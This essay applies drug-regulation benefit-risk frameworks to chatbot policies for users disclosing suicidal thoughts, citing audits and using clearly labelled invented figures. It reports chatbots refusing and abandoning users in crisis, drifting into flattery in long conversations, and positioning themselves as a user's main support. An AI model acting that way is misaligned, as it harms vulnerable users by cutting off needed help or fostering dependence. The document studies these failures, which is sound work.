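# Benefit-risk assessment for language models that talk with people in crisis

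## What benefit-risk assessment is and why people in crisis raise the question

Benefit-risk assessment is a documented judgement on whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms for a stated group of people and a stated use, given what remains uncertain about both. Regulators of medicines and medical devices make this judgement before they let a product onto the market, and they revise it as new evidence comes in. The same question now arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people who are thinking about suicide talk to them. Someone has to decide how the model should respond to them, and any choice is likely to help some people and harm others.

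Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find it safe and effective for the use described on its label. All drugs can have adverse effects, so a company shows that its drug is safe by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks, as the FDA explains in its guidance to drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). A cancer drug that makes most patients ill can be safe in this sense, while a headache tablet that rarely causes liver failure may not be.

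On this view, a drug's safety depends on who takes it and what else they could take. The FDA accepts more risk where patients have no other treatment, and less where many milder treatments exist or where the people taking the drug are healthy. If the balance is unfavourable for patients in general, the agency can still approve the drug for a subgroup in which it is favourable. It judges the intended population as a whole, so it may refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly accept, for example when benefits are modest or vary widely and a serious, irreversible harm is hard to predict or prevent. The agency also concedes that some things will still be unknown when it decides, and its first example is how often rare serious adverse events occur. Both points also apply fairly well to suicidal chatbot users.

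### How regulators came to structure the judgement

Regulators weighed benefits against risks long before they agreed on how to do it. *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* (Angelis and Phillips, 2020) recounts interviews with more than 50 drug experts at six European agencies, who disagreed about what "benefit" and "risk" meant. Many also confused the size of an effect with the chance of experiencing it. For example, a careless summary could use the same words for a drug that ends the pain of one patient in ten and a drug that reduces everyone's pain by a tenth. To address this, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, adopted a simple four-cell matrix in 2009, covering favourable effects, unfavourable effects and the uncertainty about each.

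The EMA's larger effort, a methodology project in five stages, dates from the same year. According to its *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012), the project team first described how six agencies reached their judgements, then reviewed three frameworks and 18 quantitative approaches. Next it modelled five drugs that were under review, working with small teams of the assessors responsible for them. In the fourth stage it recommended tools, mainly PrOACT-URL, a sequence of steps for setting out a decision, and the effects table, which lists the definition, measured results and remaining doubts for each benefit and harm. In the fifth stage it piloted that table. Angelis and Phillips report that since 2015 the EMA has requested an effects table with applications for new active substances.

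In the United States, Congress passed a 2012 law, the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, that required the FDA to adopt a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework" for new drugs. Congress wanted balanced consideration, consistency and clearer communication of the reasons for a decision. It specified that the requirement did not change the criteria for approval. The FDA developed the Benefit-Risk Framework, a table that describes in words the condition, its current treatments, the drug's benefits and risks, and ways of managing those risks. The final guidance of October 2023 explains this reasoning to companies but is not binding on them or the agency.

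### Words and numbers

The American framework is qualitative, while the European project tended towards quantitative methods. Angelis and Phillips call an assessment qualitative if it has only the parts that every benefit-risk assessment needs, which are objectives, options, evidence, and some view of the consequences and how much they matter. It becomes semi-quantitative when the assessors put figures on values, uncertainties and trade-offs, and fully quantitative when they also use a formula to combine the figures into a result. The best-known fully quantitative method is multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which places every effect on a common scale, weights it and gives each option one overall score.

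Their case for the formula rests partly on psychology. People can hold only a handful of considerations in mind at once, and in a 1996 analysis of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, only about 5% favoured the clinicians. These studies give a reason to combine considerations arithmetically, but not to trust the weights assigned to them. Unlike a prediction, a weight can't be checked against later events, since none will show how many sleepless nights are worth one hospital admission.

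In a model of treatments for overactive bladder, two drugs came out worse than a placebo once their effects were combined, because their small to modest benefits did not make up for their side effects. This had not been evident from the separate results for each effect. One of the two authors ran the workshops that produced such models, so their praise of the method may not be impartial, but a reader of a long table could easily miss such a result.

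The European Medicines Agency project team concluded more modestly that a full model is most useful in difficult or contentious cases, where the balance is close or many effects conflict, and that a structured discussion may be enough elsewhere. In the trials, each team finished its model in less than a working day, and participants on average rated the modelling above their usual process on all 20 questions. Those ratings measure assessors' opinions of the exercise, not whether their decisions improved. The project team also noted that a decision tree, which maps chance events and their outcomes, may sometimes suit a problem better than multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), especially when uncertainty dominates. Decisions about suicidal users are contentious, involve many conflicting effects and are dominated by uncertainty, so it is not obvious in advance which tool fits.

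### What clinicians mean by suicidal thinking

For a benefit-risk assessment, a person in crisis is someone with current suicidal thoughts, recent self-harm or another acute mental state in which serious harm is possible soon. The definition is broad because clinicians treat suicidal thinking as a matter of degree. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a range that begins with a passive wish to be dead, without any intention of acting on it, and continues through active thoughts of ending one's life, planning, intent and preparation to an attempt. Self-harm that relieves emotional pain without any wish to die is a distinct behaviour, though it is associated with a higher risk of suicide later. Clinicians use structured instruments to place a patient on this range, most notably the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale,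 which lets different services describe severity in the same terms.

A person's level of risk can rise or fall, sometimes within a single conversation, so a chatbot's assessment based on one message may be out of date a few messages later. Risk levels are also poor predictors of death. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some people rated as low risk by clinicians will act on thoughts they never voiced. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, but most AI systems have no access to a user's history.

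Litman's estimate implies that even a chatbot that identified high-risk users perfectly would respond mostly to people who were going to survive. The assessment should therefore include how the chatbot's responses help or harm these people, as well as the deaths it might prevent.

### How many people in crisis use chatbots

The most direct figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers the more severe part of the clinical range and leaves out users who express only a passive wish to be dead. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts the company's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October 2025 share still held, about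 1.35 million people a week would be having such conversations on ChatGPT alone.

OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially, because even a small error rate can distort the measured share of a rare event. If the true share is 0.15% and the detection system wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, the measured share would be about 0.25%, and two in five flagged users would be false alarms. Missing veiled language would lower the figure. The system also has only the text to go on, and a novelist or a worried parent can write the same words as a person in crisis. The figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

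Outsiders cannot easily check what happens when people in crisis talk with chatbots. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst who wrote about chatbots for the US Congress, observed that much of what is known about these interactions comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Independent surveys exist, but nearly all of them ask about mental health support in general, which covers exam nerves as well as suicidal thoughts. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 reports that almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, which covers the same ages, reports a share of 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people. Of these users, 63.3% had told nobody about it, so parents and doctors will often be unaware that a chatbot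 is involved.

Estimates for adults vary widely. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 22% of American adults have used a chatbot for mental health advice at least once. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 35.2% of a commercial online panel aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health support at least once a week. Weekly users can't outnumber people who have ever used it in the same population, so the samples or the questions must differ considerably. Some of the gap is probably because the panel was younger and made up of people who answer surveys online.

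Use does seem to rise with need. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The Trevor Project, an American suicide prevention organisation for LGBTQ+ young people, has followed 1,689 of them since 2023. In that study, 38% had considered suicide at the outset, and 40% reported having used a chatbot for mental health support. These are not necessarily the same people, but the two groups very likely overlap.

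The most relevant evidence comes from a British poll, Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, in which 21% of those who had used chatbots this way said they had received useful information on managing suicidal thoughts, including directions to helplines. These are self-reports, and the sample may be missing people whom a chatbot had failed badly. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) write in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* that it is unknown how many people with suicidal thoughts intend to seek help from a chatbot. Their own study of 58 people with depression or anxiety was too small to determine the rate.

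### A use that nobody has assessed

The FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, according to the GAO. Two companies have advertised that their purpose-built mental health chatbots hold an FDA designation for faster review, which does not guarantee authorisation. But in the Mental Health UK poll, 66% of users had gone to general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed for mental health care.

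The central difficulty is that language models are already talking to people in crisis while experts deliberate. By contrast, when the FDA withholds approval from a new drug, the drug stays off the market and patients remain as they were. A language model also already has a response policy, which is whatever its developer has set it to do after a disclosure (a message in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts or a similar risk). Refusing to engage is one such policy, even if the developer chose it to stay out of mental health care. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that cutting off the conversation may abandon a user at a moment of crisis, and that this may itself be a harm.

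Saltz and Leibowicz call such use "off-label", the term for prescribing a licensed medicine for a purpose the regulator never approved. Chatbots have fewer safeguards than the comparison suggests, because an off-label medicine has at least passed an assessment for some other use, and a doctor prescribes it. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that everyday chatbot use complicates the idea of an "intended use", and with it the ideas of benefit-risk and performance after release. The FDA has started to ask about this, and on 6 November 2025 it put questions on generative AI devices for mental health to an advisory committee. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, described members who seemed shocked and at times lost for words.

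No published work appears to have applied a full regulatory method to the choice between response policies, though this is based on single searches of PubMed and one preprint archive, which could have missed work under another name. A recent review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, claims more broadly that chatbots can both supply dangerous information and fail to direct people to help, and that no existing framework for AI mental health tools addresses both risks. That may be true of frameworks written for AI, but drug regulators have long dealt with products that can both injure patients and fail to work, and their methods account for both.

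*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) comes closest to a benefit-risk assessment. It describes a method for testing AI psychotherapists automatically, in which other language models grade the sessions on quality of care (including the patient's progress and the therapeutic relationship) and on risk (including acute crises and adverse outcomes). The method leaves warning signs, such as a temporary rise in hopelessness, for people to interpret, because useful therapy can cause them too. These scores could fill several rows of an effects table, but a developer would still have to decide how much added risk better care justifies, and estimate what would have happened to the same users under a different policy.

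## Setting the question: who decides, for which users, between which options

Assessors have to say which decision they are informing before they can weigh benefits against harms. PrOACT-URL, named for the initials of its eight headings, is the sequence of steps that the European Medicines Agency project recommended, and it starts with defining the decision. The project team adapted it from *Smart Choices*, a 1999 book about decisions of every kind. The table below gives the question under each heading. Its last column follows a worked example, IMI PROTECT's *PrOACT-URL Framework*, in which a European research project on drug safety assessed natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. The drug had been on the market for some time when cases of a rare and dangerous brain infection appeared.

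| Heading | What it asks | Natalizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What is the decision, who makes it, and does the difficulty lie in uncertainty, conflicting aims or both? | Should the drug stay on the market despite the infections? |
| Objectives | What is the aim, and which benefits and harms count? | Fewer relapses and slower disability, against brain infection, seizures and other harms |
| Alternatives | What are the options? | Natalizumab, two other drugs or a placebo |
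| Consequences | How does each option perform on each benefit and harm? | Results from regulators' reports and published studies |
| Trade-offs | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | A weighted comparison of the four options |
| Uncertainty | How wrong could the data be, and would that change the balance? | The same comparison with other weights and infection rates |
| Risk tolerance | How much risk should the decision maker accept for this product? | Left out |
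| Linked decisions | Does the decision fit earlier ones, and what precedent does it set? | Left out |

Natalizumab ranked above all three alternatives even after the researchers counted the infections. They separated the question of whether regulators should have approved the drug from the question of whether it should stay on the market once the infections were known. A general-purpose chatbot raises the second question, because people are already using it when evidence of rare severe harm arrives.

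### Who decides, and for whom

The European table lists industry, regulators, prescribers and patients as possible decision makers. A chatbot has no prescriber, so nobody checks whether it suits a person before they confide in it. The other roles are less distinct than for a drug. One company trains the model, another may build an app on it and add its own instructions, and governments can limit what both may do. Meta supplies a filter for self-harm content with its Llama models but lets app builders choose whether to use it, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. In China, rules introduced on 15 July 2026 require companion chatbot platforms to intervene when a user is in crisis (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). Each of these parties has different options, so an assessment that doesn't name its decision maker may compare policies that nobody can choose between.

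Assessors also need to define the group of users carefully, because a response policy can change who belongs to it. A drug for high blood pressure doesn't affect who has high blood pressure when treatment begins. But if users learn that a disclosure ends the conversation, some will stop disclosing, and the company's records may then look better while the users are no safer. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a writer who worded his questions to a chatbot to hide that he was suicidal. Assessors can reduce this problem by counting everyone from their first disclosure, before the policy has affected them, but they will still miss people who never disclose because of what they have heard about the chatbot.

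### The aim of a response policy

Under "objectives", assessors state their aim and choose which benefits and harms to count. A referral is useful only if the person gets help through it, but assessors may want to count every referral as a benefit because referrals are easy to detect and some laws now require them. If they do, a policy of pasting a helpline number into every reply will score well even if nobody calls.

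*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians, advocates and researchers. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. But 60% reported taking another step known to help, such as using a coping exercise, seeking professional care or talking to a friend or relative. The paper concludes that a chatbot should make people readier to take such steps while reducing any intention to harm themselves.

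That is a workable aim, and it treats a referral as one means among several. The percentages are less trustworthy because the respondents were volunteers and could not include anyone who had died. Of those who responded, 79% were satisfied with their conversation, and only four described active suicidal thoughts at the time.

A developer also has its own aims, such as avoiding lawsuits. It may give these some weight but should list them separately from the benefits to users, because a policy that mainly protects the company is easy to present as one that protects the user.

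### Why "deploy or not" is the wrong question

A regulator can keep a new drug off the market, but the same choice makes little sense for a general-purpose model, which people use to write code or plan meals and in which some users bring up suicide unprompted. Withdrawing the model would remove all its other uses because of a small share of conversations, while leaving it available would not determine how it should respond in them. The European Medicines Agency's list of options for a drug already in use is closer to what a developer needs: do nothing, limit how long patients take it, restrict the conditions it is used to treat, or suspend it.

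A model that stays available can follow roughly five kinds of response policy. The most restrictive is to give a referral and end the topic. Google's published policy for Gemini was of this kind in February 2026. As Saltz and Leibowicz summarize it, if a message very probably concerned suicide, the model would point to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. A second policy is to give a referral and keep talking. OpenAI's published approach, which combined empathy with directions to professional care, was closer to this. A third is open conversation, in which the model has no fixed referral and mentions outside help only where it seems useful.

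Transferring the user to a human is harder to arrange. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to human support. Draft rules in China would have required a person to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this logistically complicated. It also repeated the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a person suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make things worse.

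OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a milder version, available since May. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative. If automated monitoring detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert this person. Trained reviewers decide whether to send a short notification that contains nothing from the chat, and they try to do so within an hour. Nobody joins the conversation, and the feature helps only people who set it up beforehand. Chatterjee (2026) warned in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setup may be difficult for someone in crisis.

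A developer can also restrict any of these policies by age or severity. Common Sense Media (2025) judged the leading chatbots fundamentally unsafe for teenagers who want mental health support. This supports a stricter policy for minors, but they can often misstate their age. Severity is harder to establish than age. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that six major models tested by the company Mpathic mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. A policy that depends on severity would therefore work worst for people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

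Whether to deploy is a real question for a product built for therapy. The product has a stated use, which a regulator can authorise or refuse without affecting people who use language models for other things, such as help with a tax return. Its maker can ask about earlier suicide attempts before treatment starts and employ staff to take over in an emergency. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which digital programmes with human support did about as well as in-person therapy, while programmes that people used alone were less successful because many dropped out. The maker could also exclude people with suicidal thoughts, much as a drug label excludes patients with liver disease. But the product would still need a response policy, because some users will develop such thoughts during treatment or hide them at the start.

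### Three options for an invented example

Suppose that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has to choose a response policy for adults who disclose suicidal thoughts. In this invented example, the developer has no staff to take over conversations and deals with minors under a separate policy. It is considering three options:

- Option A gives a referral and declines further discussion.
- Option B gives a referral, asks about the user's safety and about barriers to seeking help, and keeps talking.
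- Option C talks openly, with no set referral.

A barrier might be the cost of treatment, fear of a forced hospital stay or not knowing what to say. All three options forbid the model to give information about suicide methods, but a model can break this rule, and it has more chances to in a longer conversation. Option B differs from option A in more than one way, so if B did better, the developer would not know whether the questions or the continued conversation was the reason.

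### What chatbots do now

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a disclosure, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. When the chatbot gave a referral, the simulated user declined it, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. The user kept declining for as long as the referrals continued, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

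Every conversation contained a referral, nearly always in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in persistence, which the researchers defined as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help. Persistence averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the rest in between. The severity of the user's suicidal thoughts made less difference. Persistence was only 1.26 refusals higher when the user stated an intention to act than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. The table shows how often four of the chatbots responded in each of four ways when the user declined help.

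| Share of replies to refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 94.6% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came close to option A, as it repeated the referral and did little else. Claude Opus 5.5 opened with a referral and then behaved more like option C. Its low persistence is slightly misleading, because in 76% of its conversations it recommended outside help again after the user had changed the subject. GPT-5.6 Luna was nearer to option B but, like the others, hardly ever asked about barriers. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help included such a question, so option B in full is largely untried.

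No chatbot followed option C from the start, and in some places the law is an obstacle to it. Nepal and colleagues note that since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

The perfect record on first referrals has limits, because the simulated users were explicit about their distress and the researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that apps may add. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) graded 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's side, sometimes with only implicit signs of distress. In 35.3% of the cases where a model recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of these cases the model still offered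 some route to a human, but in 5.5% it offered none.

In an earlier audit, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 clinicians and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model, and graded every reply. The clients revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, including hopelessness and an earlier attempt. Only 14% of the replies invited the client to say more about the risk. These invitations became rarer as the risk factors accumulated, and by the seventh message the model was only 16% as likely to give one as at the start. It nearly always encouraged the client to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies.

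Most of the chatbots in the 2026 audit did the opposite. All but the three most persistent offered to continue in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals. Newer training may explain some of the difference, but the scripts also differed. The simulated users in 2026 often asked the chatbot to keep talking, while the fictional clients in 2025 only described their troubles. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model, so their result shows that withdrawal can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

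### Handing over or staying in the conversation

People who favour an early handover think that a chatbot should act like a trained bystander. Suicide prevention courses for lay people, known as gatekeeper training, teach them to raise the subject of suicide openly, persuade the person to get help and connect them with someone who can provide it. The gatekeeper is not supposed to become the person's main support. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the person's main support. A chatbot is always available and never reacts with shock, so it may take the place of people who could notice that something is wrong and visit. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend.

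Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. Rein and colleagues had testers try to provoke failures from one model in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations, most often flattery or excessive agreement. Ordinary users would presumably see fewer violations, since they wouldn't be trying to cause them. But OpenAI has also found that its safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, according to Saltz and Leibowicz.

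Others argue that withdrawal is itself a harm. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe a person who has finally found somewhere to speak and then meets a scripted refusal. They say this person may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help from anyone. They compare the refusal to ending therapy suddenly and without a transition, which counts as abandonment. They accept that a model needs limits, but want it to acknowledge the user's distress, explain the limit plainly and work out a next step with them. Judd and colleagues add that clinicians do not plant the idea of suicide by asking about it, and that treatments that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents became frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and they went to sleep without calling.

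Neither case is strong enough to decide the matter. Ni and Yang offer a theory illustrated with a user's post, but they do not estimate how often the harm occurs. The research on asking about suicide concerns human clinicians and may not carry over to software. The argument for early handover depends on someone being there to receive the user, and option A provides only a phone number. In a "warm handoff", one provider directly connects a patient with the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Much of the argument for early handover therefore supports a transfer to a human more than it supports option A.

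Both sides want the user to end up talking to a person, but they disagree about whether more conversation with the chatbot makes this more or less likely. If more conversation builds the user's readiness to talk to someone, option B should do better than option A. If it relieves the distress that would otherwise have led the user to call a friend, option A may do better despite its coldness. Nepal and colleagues describe the best form of continued engagement as untested, and their study had no human users. An experiment that randomly assigned real users to the two policies would be far more informative than another audit of what models write.

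### Compared with what

The judgment on any of these options also depends on the comparator, which is the alternative that assessors measure it against. For a drug, this is usually a placebo or an established treatment. Natalizumab did better than all of its comparators, so the choice of comparator did not matter, but a chatbot could easily do better than one and worse than another.

In the invented example, under option B, 300 of every 1,000 adults who disclose suicidal thoughts tell a doctor, therapist, relative or friend about them within a week. The table gives figures, also invented, for the same 1,000 people under four comparators.

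| Comparator (invented figures) | Tell someone within a week | Result for option B |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 250 | 50 more |
| Previous version of the chatbot | 340 | 40 fewer |
| Crisis line, if everyone speaks to a counsellor | 600 | 300 fewer |
| Crisis line, if everyone gets the number and 100 call | 285 | 15 more |

Option B performs the same in every row, but it looks beneficial in two rows and harmful in the other two. The last figure assumes that 60 of the 100 callers (60%) go on to tell someone, and that the other 900 people behave as they would without a chatbot, which adds 225. A crisis line may be much better than a chatbot for the people who call it and still be a weak alternative for a group in which few people call. An assessor who applies the results for callers to everyone will make the chatbot look worse than it is.

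The previous version is probably the easiest comparator for a developer to test, but developers can't assume that an update is safer in every respect. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found leading models far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But in all five pairs that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer version was less persistent in recommending outside help. An update that improves on a poor predecessor may also still be a poor policy.

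A waiting list is a natural comparator for a therapy product whose users would otherwise be waiting for an appointment. This comparison may overstate the product's benefit, because people who expect treatment soon can put off looking for help elsewhere. A waiting list is less relevant to a general-purpose chatbot, because many of its users have probably never asked for treatment.

To choose between options A, B and C, the developer should compare them with one another, since those are the policies it can adopt. Whether a chatbot should talk with suicidal users at all is a separate question, which requires comparing the chatbot with what those users would have done without it. About a third of the respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' study had no professional, friend or relative available when their crisis came. For them, the alternative to the chatbot may have been no conversation at all,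 while someone else might have woken a sister. The answer depends on how many users are in each position, which has to be estimated.

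## Completing the FDA framework row by row

The FDA's Benefit-Risk Framework has five rows. The first two, "analysis of condition" and "current treatment options", describe what patients face without the new drug. The next two, "benefit" and "risk and risk management", cover the drug itself. In each row, reviewers list the main facts and their weaknesses under "evidence and uncertainties" and their inferences under "conclusions and reasons". In the final row, they combine everything into a judgement. The two columns let a critic see whether they disagree with the reviewers about the facts or about the inferences.

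The framework requires no scores or weights, so the developer in the invented example can start on it immediately. The developer assesses option B, in which the model gives a referral, asks about the user's safety and barriers to seeking help, and keeps talking.

### The condition

The first row of the FDA framework covers how common the condition is, how it progresses, how often it kills and whether some groups fare worse than others. Nock, Borges and colleagues (2008) surveyed nearly 85,000 adults in 17 countries for *Cross-national prevalence and risk factors for suicidal ideation, plans and attempts*. About 9% had seriously considered suicide at some point and just under 3% had attempted it, so roughly three in ten of those who considered suicide went on to attempt it. About 60% of those who went from thoughts to a plan or an attempt did so within a year of the first thoughts. A user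 who discloses suicidal thoughts soon after they begin may therefore be in the most dangerous period. The surveys relied on memory and could not include anyone who had died.

The risk is higher after self-harm. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) pooled 177 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. Within a year, about 16% had harmed themselves again and survived, and 1.6% had died by suicide. After five years, 3.9% had died by suicide. The developer should use these rates only as a rough upper limit for its users as a group, because many of them have suicidal thoughts but have never harmed themselves.

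Suicide risk also differs between groups. Saltz and Leibowicz note that women attempt suicide more often than men, but men die by suicide more often, and that young people, veterans and transgender youth are among those at higher risk. Recent legal trouble, isolation and access to lethal means increase the risk. Close relationships and reasons for living reduce it, even for someone with many risk factors.

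None of this lets anyone predict which person will die. In *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016) combined 37 studies that followed psychiatric patients over time. About one in twenty patients classified as high-risk died by suicide over roughly five years. Almost half of all suicides were among patients classified as lower-risk, because that group was much larger. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, some clinicians doubt that they should assign risk levels at all, since a "high-risk" label can lead to unwanted and harmful treatment for someone no longer in acute distress.

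In the conclusions column, the developer could write that the condition is serious, that most people survive it, and that nobody can reliably predict who will die. A response policy that limits care to users with a high risk score would therefore miss many of the people who later die.

### What people in crisis can already get

The second row covers existing treatments, including non-drug ones. The FDA asks how well they work, what harm they do and whom they fail to reach. For option B, the most relevant service is the crisis line, since the referral is usually to one.

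Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes*. Callers became significantly less suicidal between the start and the end of the call. The researchers reached 380 of them within about three weeks and found that their hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall. The study had no control group, so some callers may have improved anyway, because people tend to call at their worst moment. Nearly two-thirds did not take part in the follow-up, and they may have done worse than those who did.

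A later study used random assignment to compare calls taken by counsellors with and without a particular training course. In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2013), Gould, Cross and colleagues randomised the order in which 17 centres received the course, and monitored calls from 1,410 suicidal people. Callers who reached a trained counsellor were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call. The improvement was linked to counsellors exploring reasons for living and friends or relatives who could help. This offers some support for the questions in option B, although these counsellors were human and the callers had chosen to ring.

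Neither study shows how many deaths crisis lines prevent. A trial that left some suicidal callers' calls unanswered would be unethical, and it would need an enormous number of callers to detect a difference in deaths.

The evidence on emergency care is stronger. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,376 patients from eight American emergency departments who had recently attempted or considered suicide. The departments first provided usual care, then also screened all patients for suicide risk, and finally added further assessment, written safety information and phone calls after discharge. In the year after their visit, about 23% of the usual-care patients attempted suicide, compared with about 18% of those who received the full programme. Screening alone made no meaningful difference. Because the phases came one after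 another, other changes over time could explain part of the gap.

*Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) supports the same conclusion. Staff at five emergency departments for veterans helped patients write a plan of warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact, and then telephoned them. Over six months, about 3% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with just over 5% at four comparison sites. The sites were not assigned at random, so their patients may have differed from the start. But in both studies, the programme that helped patients continued after the first contact, unlike a phone number on a screen.

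How much a waiting list helps a suicidal person depends on what they do while they wait. Saltz and Leibowicz cite counts in which more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and list cost, stigma, distance and distrust among the reasons. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear that a counsellor will send the police or that they will be hospitalised against their will. The supply of services also varies by country. About 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, where a referral written for Americans is of little use.

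The developer could conclude that existing care helps many of the people who reach it, and that the largest unmet need is among people who do not reach it. The question about barriers in option B is meant for that group.

### Benefit and risk

The FDA lists examples of what reviewers should consider for the next two rows. The table shows the examples that matter most here and how fully the developer could address them for option B.

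| Row | What the FDA asks | What the developer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Does the measured outcome matter to patients, or predict one that does? | Partly. Telling a friend or doctor is valuable in itself, but the developer would have to assume that it leads to fewer attempts |
| Benefit | How large is the effect, and how precise is the estimate? | Unknown without a comparison among real users |
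| Benefit | Do some people benefit much more than others? | Unknown, and the chatbot has little information about who its users are |
| Benefit | How long does the effect last? | Unknown unless users agree to later contact |
| Risk | How severe, likely and reversible is each harm? | Severity and reversibility are clear, but likelihood is not |
| Risk | Can anyone predict, monitor or prevent the harm? | Partly during the conversation, and hardly at all after it |
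| Risk | How certain is it that the product caused the harm? | Seldom certain in a single case, because these users were already at risk |
| Risk | Could people misuse the product? | Testers can measure how often the model breaks its rule against giving information about suicide methods |
| Risk | Do the measures for managing risk work? | Tests can show whether the model follows the policy, but not whether the policy protects people |

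The developer can answer most of the questions about what the model writes, but few about what happens to the user. In a drug trial, the company examines patients at fixed intervals and tries to find those who drop out. A chatbot company has a complete log of the conversation, but the log ends when the user closes the window. It will include a dangerous reply but not the user's talk with a sister the next morning. If the developer relies on its logs, it will see more of the bad replies than of the good outcomes, and will also miss most deaths.

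Two of the FDA's other questions raise problems for option B. One is whether patients can tell early if the drug is working, so that those who get no benefit can stop taking it. A person with a headache can judge this within an hour, but a lonely user may feel better after each conversation while still drifting away from people who could help. The other is whether the patients most likely to benefit are also the most likely to be harmed. For option B they may well be, because someone with nobody else to talk to has the most to gain from talking to the model and is also the most likely to become dependent on it.

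### Whether unmet need excuses the uncertainty

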